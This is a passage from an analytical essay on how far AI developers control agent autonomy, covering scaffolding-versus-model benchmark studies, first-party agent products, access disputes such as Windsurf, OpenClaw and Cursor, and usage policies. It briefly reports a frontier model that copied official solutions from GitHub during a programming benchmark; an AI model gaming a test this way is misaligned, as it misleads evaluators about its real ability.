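On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each further step. OpenAI also asked for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI thereby concedes much of the argument about incentives, since a company wouldn't need its competitors to be bound by the same rule if caution didn't put it at a disadvantage.

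These commitments also last only as long as the companies want them to. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models grow stronger, and dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, so it shows that the company will sometimes slow down by choice.

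Almost all of this restraint concerns which models the companies train and release. It doesn't reduce the autonomy that customers can switch on in models already on sale. OpenAI's pause began in August, the same month Anthropic made auto mode the default. Anthropic announced the extension to its apps less than six weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace.

Amodei might reasonably deny any contradiction. Business Standard reports that he opposes handing government to AI systems but thinks greater autonomy in specific tasks, such as drug discovery and software development, could be useful. A company can believe that its next model is too dangerous to rush and still trust its current one to edit files unsupervised.

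Decisions about models can also affect how much autonomy agents have. A customer can't run GPT-6.1 Astra autonomously if OpenAI won't release it, and OpenAI withheld it because of the kind of behaviour that makes an unsupervised agent dangerous. Withholding a stronger model also limits how much autonomy is worth granting, since weaker agents fail more often at long tasks. But as with Mythos Preview, the restriction applies equally to people who meant to approve every step.

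When developers restrict autonomy directly, the limits are narrow. Codex always asks for approval before using a connected tool whose maker has labelled the action destructive. Claude Code has a short list of actions that it won't approve automatically in any mode, including dangerous deletion commands, though users who bypass the other checks with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` can turn that prompt off too.

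## How much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffolding

A customer who can't get GPT-6.1 Astra has to run an agent on a weaker model. If good scaffolding can make up the difference, the bookshop's contractor could get much the same results from an older model, and developers who withhold their best models do very little to limit what agents can do. Otherwise, those developers are withholding an ability that nobody building on their other models can recreate.

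Researchers usually change either the model or the scaffolding and keep the other fixed, because an agent needs both to do anything.

### An early estimate, in units of training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or running it inside an agent like AutoGPT. These improvements are hard to compare because they raise scores on different tests, so for each one Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra training would have raised the score by the same amount.

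Suppose a model is trained with an amount of computing *C*, and an improvement raises its score on a test. If a model without the improvement would need training compute *C*′ to reach the raised score, the improvement's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

Researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. A model without tools would need even more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so adding tools improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

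"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews ways to improve a model after its initial training, including scaffolding. Most of them raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The paper concludes that many more people could raise the abilities of frontier models than could afford to train one, and suggests that developers adopt safeguards before a model's measured abilities seem to require them.

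The figures are weaker evidence about scaffolding than that conclusion suggests. Toolformer's gain came from retraining the model, which requires access to its weights or the developer's help. Developers now teach models to use tools before selling them, so an outsider can't get that gain again. For agent scaffolding, the paper gives only one figure, a gain above 10 on a programming test for an agent called LATS, which used about 80 times as much computing per answer as a plain prompt. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

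### One model in several scaffolds

Later comparisons mostly report success rates. In the most careful of them, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is about as small as an agent can be. Its main part is under 100 lines long and its only tool is the command line, according to SWE-bench (2025), which uses it to compare models.

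Agents given the same task twice don't always get the same result, so Liu and Han also reran their tests with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was detectably better than another, though one could cost up to four times as much as another to run with the same model.

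METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found a similar result for time horizons. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step. It compared these with the two commercial products by repeatedly resampling the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. METR warns that its versions of the two products were rough, and that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests run unattended.

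Scaffolding mattered much more in some other tests. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests how well agents analyse data on where genes are active in tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a minimal scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness specialised for the work. The gains came mainly on tasks with many steps. Scaffolding may matter less for programming because models have been trained so heavily on programming that a specialised scaffold adds little.

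*EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks such as comparing products or planning, has the best example of scaffolding making up for a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 10 tasks in Qwen Code, another company's harness, but 25 in Codex. That matched GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, which completed 25 in Qwen Code.

But that harness was OpenAI's own. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 82 difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of them in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a general-purpose harness. Claude and Gemini also did better in their developers' products. Six models from other companies gained little or nothing from running in Claude Code. If a scaffold works best with the models its maker trained, a customer who loses access to those models also loses some of the scaffold's value.

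A faulty scaffold can also hide a model's ability. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% when researchers connected it minimally to a test and 73.4% when they connected it fully. Large differences between scaffolds therefore often show how bad the worst one is. Somebody trying to get around a developer's refusal would use the best scaffold available, so the relevant measure is how much better a weaker model can perform with good scaffolding than with ordinary scaffolding.

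### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The most striking difference between scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published scores for the model of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long (compaction). It relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

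The two headline scores also come from different amounts of reasoning. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, so the harness evidently made far more difference than the reasoning setting.

OpenAI had found the same thing in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and also dropped its oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game almost from scratch each turn. OpenAI had an interest in better scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC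 Prize's own results for Astra support it.

OpenAI designed and controls the features responsible for the 36-point gap between two programs running the same model at the same setting, so the gap is weaker evidence for the scaffolding view than it first appears. OpenAI's customers can turn these features on, but they can't see the hidden reasoning or store a readable copy of it themselves. In this case, part of what the scaffolding did now happens on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could withdraw it.

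The scores have also misled people about how much the model improved. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% in its summary of the results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new model added about 55 points with the scaffolding held fixed. That is more than the better harness added with Astra held fixed.

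### Several models in one scaffold

Other tests that keep the scaffolding the same also show large differences between models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares programming figures for models released within a year of each other.

| Scaffolding held fixed | Test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 52.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% |
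| Claude Code | Everyday digital tasks (*EverydayBench*) | Claude Haiku 5.5, 24.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 54.5% |
| Terminus-2 | Harbor-Index (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% | GPT-5.5, 19.5% |
| Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% |

Shi and colleagues also made the broadest comparison, running eight models in two harnesses each on 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. Including small, cheap models widened the gap between models, so comparing only the strongest would have given a lower ratio.

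The survey also suggests that scaffolding matters less as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some of this narrowing may be because the later range covers fewer scaffolds and because scores near the top of a test have less room to differ.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite for long tasks and models of similar strength. On another programming test, SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and it rose to 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, or about twice the spread among the six models. The paper also cites a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model moved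 from a scaffold built for programming to a general one.

Zhang and colleagues are probably right that a ranking of similar models can mostly reflect scaffolding. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists ten models that scored between 70.0% and 76.8% in the same minimal agent, so the models themselves differed little. But they deliberately leave out cases where one model is much stronger than the others. Those cases matter most for developer control, because a customer refused by all the leading developers would have to use a weaker model.

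### Training the loop into the model

AutoGPT's failures in 2023 came partly from asking a model to do work it had not been trained to do. Developers now train models on such work. Reid and colleagues attribute much of current agents' ability to this training, particularly to reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

During training, the developer gives the model tools, a computer to work on and a task such as repairing a program. The model makes many attempts, each of which may take dozens of steps, and software checks whether the repaired program passes its tests. The model's parameters are then adjusted to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. A model that reads an error message and tries a different command will finish more tasks than one that repeats the command that failed. Training therefore strengthens the habit of recovering from errors, even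 though no programmer has written a rule for it, and it can improve planning in the same way.

In 2023 programmers had to supply these habits from outside the model, as Nakajima did with BabyAGI's task queue. Strong models now seem to need much less of this. In separate tests, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its access to the command line, and used a year-old version of it. Each time, Claude Opus 5 solved as many of the 45 hard problems as usual, give or take one.

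Models still benefit from direction on more open-ended work. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose training data for another model, see how well that model did, and try again. The agents were reliable, with fewer than ten crashes in over 500 rounds that the researchers couldn't attribute to outside causes. But they mostly made small adjustments to their first workable idea, even when given a list of strategies and papers. They explored new methods only when the scaffolding required them to cite an earlier method and adapt it in every round. One agent then produced a selection method that beat published ones with a tenth of the data.

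Training can also fit a model to particular scaffolding. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning preserved, which helps explain why they did badly on ARC-AGI-3 without it. *SkillsBench* (2026) notes that Claude's training covered the format for skills, the instruction folders that agents like OpenClaw use. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. METR noticed that GPT-5 often ended unattended runs in Codex by offering further help. It may have learned this from training for conversations with people.

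Developers thus train for autonomy, in the sense of being able to work alone, before anyone downstream writes the loop that runs the model as an agent. This gives developers more influence over how good agents are, but it also makes their customers' part easier, because people need to know less to build an agent when more of the work has been trained into the model. AutoGPT's elaborate scaffolding got mediocre work out of GPT-4, whereas a contractor in 2026 can get good work out of Claude with a very short program.

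### Ability, permission and persistence

All of these tests measure ability, meaning how often an agent finishes its task. Scaffolding also determines an agent's permissions (which accounts and commands it can use, and whether a person has to approve what it does) and its persistence (what starts a run, how long the run continues and what carries over to the next one).

METR's agents worked without any human input in every scaffold, so its comparison can't measure the effect of an approval step. The bookshop's first two agents would probably get the same score on a test of writing replies, even though only one waits for the owner's approval.

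Persistence can vary a lot without much effect on success. The minimal harness mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its history, so it stops when that history outgrows the model's context window. That ended 11 of 45 runs with one of Liu and Han's models, compared with at most one in each of the other two harnesses. Most of those 11 runs were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two, so the larger harnesses mainly kept it working longer on problems it couldn't solve. But persistence does sometimes add ability, since average results in Kang and colleagues' experiments kept improving through 50 rounds.

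Giving an agent more permissions can raise its score without making it any better at the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that had internet access during a programming test. The model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

The evidence that models supply most of an agent's ability therefore suggests only that developers have a limited kind of control. A developer that withholds its best model makes agents worse at difficult work, such as finding an unknown flaw in a server, but does little to prevent mistakes that require only access. Scaffolding's share of an agent's ability matters little for those mistakes, because almost any model can send a customer the wrong refund or delete a mailbox if someone gives it the password and leaves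 out the approval step.

### An experiment to settle the shares

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, has a suitable design. Its researchers run every model in every harness several times and divide the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *σ* into parts:

*y*ₘₕσ = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ + *ε*ₘₕσ

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α*ₘ is the effect of model *m*, and *β*ₕ is the effect of harness *h*. The interaction *γ*ₘₕ measures how well harness *h* suits model *m*, and *ε* is the variation between repeated runs.

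The results from *EverydayBench* make a small example. Luna completed 25 tasks in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code, and GPT-6 Sol completed 30 and 25. The average is 22.5. Sol is 5 above it across the two harnesses and Luna 5 below, so *α* is ±5. Codex is also 5 above the average and Qwen Code 5 below, so *β* is ±5 as well, which leaves ±2.5 for the interaction. Squaring these numbers gives the shares of the variation, which are 44% for the model, 44% for the harness and 11% for the fit between them. (Sol used a higher reasoning setting in Codex, which inflates the harness's share, and without repeated runs the shares include some chance.)

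The same calculation gives a very different result on Liu and Han's hard tasks, where the model's share is nearly 99%. In the first run in each of the three harnesses, a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 11, 15 and 11 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 38. Both figures depend on how different the chosen models and harnesses are, so neither is the true share of an agent's ability that comes from the model.

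An experiment on developer control should therefore compare the strongest model a developer might withhold with the strongest one a refused customer could still get. Independent engineers would have equal time and money to build the best scaffolding they could for each model. The tasks should be long and include work outside programming, and each combination of model and scaffolding should run several times. If the engineers got the weaker model to match the stronger one in ordinary scaffolding, withholding the stronger model would delay a determined customer by about as long as the engineering took.

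Measuring how much the model contributes to an agent's success would not show who could have stopped the agent from taking an unauthorised action, such as sending an email without approval. Researchers would also need to vary approval steps and time limits separately, and count unauthorised actions as well as completed tasks.

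## What happens when developers sell the agents themselves

A developer that sells agents as well as models also writes the program around the model and decides when the agent has to ask for permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all started selling agents since late 2024, and they now compete with many of the companies that pay for their models.

Some people find it reassuring when a developer sells its own agents, because one company then controls the model, the permissions and the monitoring, and can restrain an agent without guessing what a customer's software is doing. Others expect the company to use its control of the model to favour its own agents. Both could be right, and the way to find out is to look at how developers have treated outside agents that depended on them.

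### From models to finished agents

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a test feature of its API. Claude received screenshots and replied with mouse clicks and keystrokes, but the customer had to supply the computer and the software that carried out these actions. With Operator, which followed in January 2025, OpenAI supplied both. A ChatGPT subscriber could ask Operator to order groceries, and it would try to do so in a browser on OpenAI's servers.

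| Date | Product | What the developer sells |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | A coding agent that works on the user's machine |
| April and May 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | A coding agent, first for the user's machine and then also in OpenAI's cloud |
| June 2025 | Gemini CLI (Google) | An open-source agent for the command line |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | An agent inside ChatGPT that combines Operator's browser with research tools |
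| October 2025 | AgentKit (OpenAI), Gemini Enterprise (Google) | Platforms on which businesses build and run agents |
| October 2026 | Claude Duet (Anthropic) | An assistant that looks for work that needs doing and carries on while the user is away |

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* also listed Cowork, Claude in Chrome and Managed Agents. With Managed Agents, the customer designs an agent and Anthropic runs the agent's loop, so a frontier developer can now supply the scaffolding for third-party agents as well as its own.

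Figures on use are patchy, and the best ones are for coding agents. Codex had more than 2 million weekly users by mid-March 2026, and its usage had grown fivefold since the start of the year. People with direct knowledge of the numbers put its usage in January at about 40% of Claude Code's, up from 5% the previous September. These figures are most of a year old, and they don't measure how much the agents did without supervision.

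Developers also withdraw agent products. Google has replaced Gemini CLI for most individual users, and OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder to close on 30 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). AgentKit's customers designed their agents on Agent Builder's canvas, and a business that had set up its approval rules there would have had to rebuild them elsewhere little more than a year after the launch.

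### Why developers want the whole agent

Suppose another company charges a programmer $20 a month for a coding tool built on Claude and pays Anthropic $12 of it. Anthropic pays for the computing. If the programmer instead buys an agent from Anthropic for $20 a month, Anthropic pays about the same for computing and keeps the extra $8, minus the cost of building and selling the agent.

A developer that sells its own agent can also keep customers more easily. Many outside tools let a programmer switch from Claude to GPT in a menu, so a developer that reaches customers only through those tools can lose them in seconds.

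Designing the model and the scaffolding together can make an agent cheaper to run. The scaffolding resends the history with each call, and the server can reuse its earlier work on that history only up to the point where the new prompt differs from the last one. If a program puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the server has to process everything again. This can be expensive, since repeated text made up most of the bill in the earlier example of a 100-call run. A company that writes its own scaffolding can avoid the problem from the start.

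First-party agents also produce better training data. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, including when the user interrupts, which it cannot do through its API. In 2025 it began training on the coding sessions of individual subscribers whose settings allow it, while its standard business terms rule out training on API customers' data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much these records improve later models, so it is hard to say how much this data motivates developers to sell their own agents.

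A developer has to weigh these gains against the risk of frightening its customers. In February 2026 investors sold shares in companies such as Salesforce, partly because they thought AI developers might build competing software, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026). Salesforce sells agents that run on those developers' models.

A company that distrusts the developer supplying its model can look for another supplier or make its own model. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor has since told US congressional committees it would look into giving up Chinese models. If developers drive other builders to open-weight models by selling their own agents, they lose some of the control they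 would need to restrain those builders' agents.

### Windsurf loses Claude

The first of the three main disputes over access concerned Windsurf, another coding editor. In spring 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models, with less than five days' notice.

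Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. He didn't give safety or autonomy as a reason. Windsurf's users could still run Claude in the editor with their own API keys.

OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and Cognition, the company behind Devin, bought the rest of the company. Claude then returned to Windsurf, which OpenAI was no longer going to buy. Windsurf's agent had not become any more cautious.

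### OpenClaw and the flat monthly price

Until April 2026, people with a flat-price monthly Claude subscription could use it to run OpenClaw. Anthropic ended this on 4 April and told customers it would soon extend the ban to all third-party harnesses. Anyone who paid by the token through the API could still run OpenClaw on Claude with the same permissions as before.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason. He said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools and was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "more about engineering constraints". Again, the stated reasons did not include safety or autonomy.

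The cost was probably real, though the most quoted estimate exaggerates it. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of Claude at API prices, while the most expensive individual plan was $200 a month. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million input tokens, $1,000 would pay for a 100,000-token request every 26 seconds for 24 hours. Few personal assistants can be that busy. Subscription usage limits also applied to OpenClaw, so nobody could have kept this up for long on a flat plan.

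A flat price still depends on most subscribers staying well below their limits, and an agent that runs overnight uses capacity its owner would have left unused. An estimated 135,000 OpenClaw agents were running at the time, so Anthropic had a reason to act even if the typical agent's usage was modest.

Cost doesn't fully explain the cutoff, because a programmer who reached the limit every week in Claude Code kept the flat price. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI seven weeks before the cutoff, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open source. In March, Anthropic had released a feature that let people message Claude from a phone and have it find and send files from their computer, which is close to what OpenClaw does.

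The timing is weaker evidence than he suggested. By November 2025, when few people had heard of OpenClaw, Anthropic had already told outside developers in its documentation that they could not run their products on Claude subscriptions without approval. Cherny also wrote changes that let OpenClaw make better use of the server's saved work, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) notes that Steinberger credited him with reducing the impact of the cutoff. A company that wanted to destroy OpenClaw would probably not have helped make it cheaper. But when Cherny explained that Anthropic was putting users of its products and API first, he was admitting that it favoured Claude Code on price.

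The change may have reduced how long some agents ran. The Next Web reports that some users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much. If the bookshop owner had been running OpenClaw on a subscription, she might have told it to check the mailbox every hour instead of every minute. But the change was a crude limit on persistence, because an owner who approved every reply paid just as much per token, and Claude Code's users could still turn off their approval prompts at no extra charge.

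Anthropic has partly retreated since then. On 15 June it was about to move agents built with its Agent SDK, a kit for programmers, from subscription limits to a separate monthly credit, but it suspended the plan within about two hours, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) ("Anthropic had just offered free agent credits, then took it back two hours later"). Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that the SDK and third-party apps still draw on subscription limits "for now".

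That notice is hard to reconcile with a warning reproduced in *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a post on the blog Invidious Musings. A programmer who connected an outside coding agent called Pi to his Claude account in July was warned that he would pay by the token. Perhaps Anthropic lets people keep the flat price if they use its SDK and charges more if they run their own agent loop. That would favour Anthropic commercially, but it would also steer people towards scaffolding that starts in Manual mode by default.

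### Cursor nearly loses GPT

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposing 12 November as the date, and said Cursor would not get its future models.

OpenAI's main reason in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* was that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The violation involved distillation, which means training one model on another's output. OpenAI's contract gave it only a short time to cancel after the acquisition.

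OpenAI did raise safety, writing that it relies on custom contracts with large partners partly to provide for "safety at scale", and that it had a new level of accountability for how people used Astra, its forthcoming model with advanced hacking abilities. But it didn't complain that Cursor's agent acted with too little approval. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explains that programmers would still have been able to use GPT in Cursor with their own API keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Those routes would have let OpenAI or a cloud company hold each account holder responsible, which might have eased OpenAI's worry about SpaceX but wouldn't have made the agent more cautious.

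OpenAI's Codex competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analyst's note, argues that OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so the loss would have been tolerable. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity for Claude.

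The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections on how people could use its models and their output. Given the history, these probably deal mainly with distillation. Neither company announced any condition about approval steps or the length of unsupervised runs.

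OpenAI apparently got better terms from SpaceX, a very large customer, by threatening to leave. This is some evidence that a developer can bargain over how another company uses its models. The bargaining may have been easier because OpenAI wanted Astra to reach more programmers and SpaceX wanted to offer a choice of models.

### Hiring and buying the builders

Developers have also tried to hire outside agent builders. On 14 February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI after turning down an offer from Meta. Sam Altman said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents".

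OpenAI gained Steinberger's experience when it hired him, but not control of OpenClaw, whose code was already public. Hiring him did not give OpenAI the power to require, for example, that every OpenClaw user approve outgoing emails. OpenAI promised to support the foundation that took over the project.

In December 2025, Meta announced that it was acquiring Manus, a Singapore-based startup with Chinese founders, whose general-purpose agent had run on other companies' models, including Claude. China blocked the purchase in 2026, but Meta launched its own agent, Muse, anyway.

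SpaceX acquired Cursor to get a strong coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX already had the Grok models, so it now has both models and an agent, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it got its agent's scaffolding and customers from another company.

Buying an agent product gives a developer control of its defaults, which hiring the people behind it doesn't. But the purchase can also make the product lose access to other developers' models, as Windsurf did even before OpenAI had completed a deal. Grok Build says it will keep supporting other companies' models. If it and other merged companies stopped, customers would find it harder to avoid a developer's restrictions by switching models within the same tool.

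### Restraint and favouritism in practice

Anthropic's agent Claude Duet asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes data, according to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026) ("Great news for Claude users"). Because Anthropic runs the agent itself, it could set this rule for everyone in the trial without negotiating with a customer or inspecting anyone's code.

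Anthropic can apply similar rules to other companies' software that runs inside Claude. In November 2026 it let outside companies put full versions of their apps there, and Adobe, HubSpot and Notion are among those with interactive connections. IT之家's *Anthropic 宣布额度免费重置* ("Anthropic announces a free reset of usage limits") reports that Claude can edit a document in such an app only if the user authorises the change. The apps can also run in other AI products that support the same standard, where Anthropic has no say.

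So selling agents themselves does make it practical for developers to limit the agents' autonomy, but it makes expanding that autonomy just as easy, as Anthropic's change of default in Claude Code showed. Duet is a small trial for American subscribers on a waiting list, and Anthropic may loosen its rules once Duet has more users and competitors.

The access disputes are little evidence that developers will use their power to make other people's agents more cautious. No developer in these disputes publicly asked for an approval step, a time limit or narrower permissions. Windsurf regained access to Claude after its ownership changed, and Cursor kept GPT after OpenAI got new contract terms. These outcomes are what one would expect if the developers cared about competition, costs and contracts, and did not particularly object to the agents themselves.

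The evidence for favouritism is stronger but not uniform. Anthropic withdrew capacity from Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it, yet offered Cursor more capacity after another frontier developer had bought it. Anthropic also kept selling API access to OpenClaw's users throughout. A developer that wanted only to protect its own agents would have been less willing to sell rivals access to its best models. Anthropic evidently values the revenue from those rivals, which limits how far it favours its own agents.

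That revenue also limits restraint. If a Max subscriber finds Duet's questions annoying, she can install OpenClaw, leave out the approval step, and buy access to the same Claude models by the token. Since October 2026 her plan has included $100 a month in API credits, which could presumably pay for some of those tokens.

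## What a developer can see and stop through its API

If the Max subscriber switches from Duet to OpenClaw, her new agent still sends every request to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could write a limit on autonomy into its terms and cut her off if she broke it. So far, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not written a general limit of this kind, and they would find it hard to tell when a customer had exceeded one.

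### What the usage policies require

A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may use its models for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends input to Claude, including API customers, people who buy through a cloud company, and the users of products built on Claude. It has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention agents.

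Most of the rules in all three concern harmful purposes, such as fraud, malware and the sexual exploitation of children. They apply equally to an agent and to somebody typing questions into a chatbot. Anthropic's short clause on agents makes users responsible for ensuring that whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems complies with the same policy, but it adds no limit on how the agents work.

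Each company also requires human involvement in certain fields. Anthropic lists eleven, including legal advice, medical treatment, credit and hiring. A qualified person with authority to change Claude's recommendation must review it before anyone relies or acts on it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* earlier limited the requirements to output that consumers see, but the current version covers anyone who uses Claude for these recommendations.

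OpenAI forbids customers to automate "high-stakes actions" in sensitive areas without human review. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* has "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording suits agents better because it now covers transactions and submissions, and an agent can submit a form without anyone making a separate decision that could be reviewed. Google requires human supervision for automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in fields such as employment and housing.

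These rules depend on what is at stake for other people and very little on how independently the agent works. An agent could reorganise a company's files for a week without consulting anyone and still comply with all three policies. Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are entirely in the affected person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.

Only one rule in the three policies applies because of autonomy itself. It covers hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, such as a vehicle or a factory press. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also enforce its own limits on things like speed and force, and stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. But nobody has to approve each movement, so the rule permits level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale,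 where the user only observes and can shut the agent off.

Software-only agents face no general limits on steps, running time or acting without approval. The bookshop's contractor can let the agent answer emails all night, but must make sure customers learn they are dealing with AI, because Anthropic requires this of agents that communicate directly with outside users.

### One request through the provider's servers

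Suppose a customer emails the bookshop to ask where an order is. The agent has looked up the order, and the contractor's program now sends Claude the second request of the run. Anthropic's server receives four things.

- An API key, which identifies the account that pays. A business with many users can add a safety identifier, a code that stands for one of them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends these codes but doesn't require them.
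- The system prompt, in which the contractor has told Claude to answer email for a bookshop and keep it brief.
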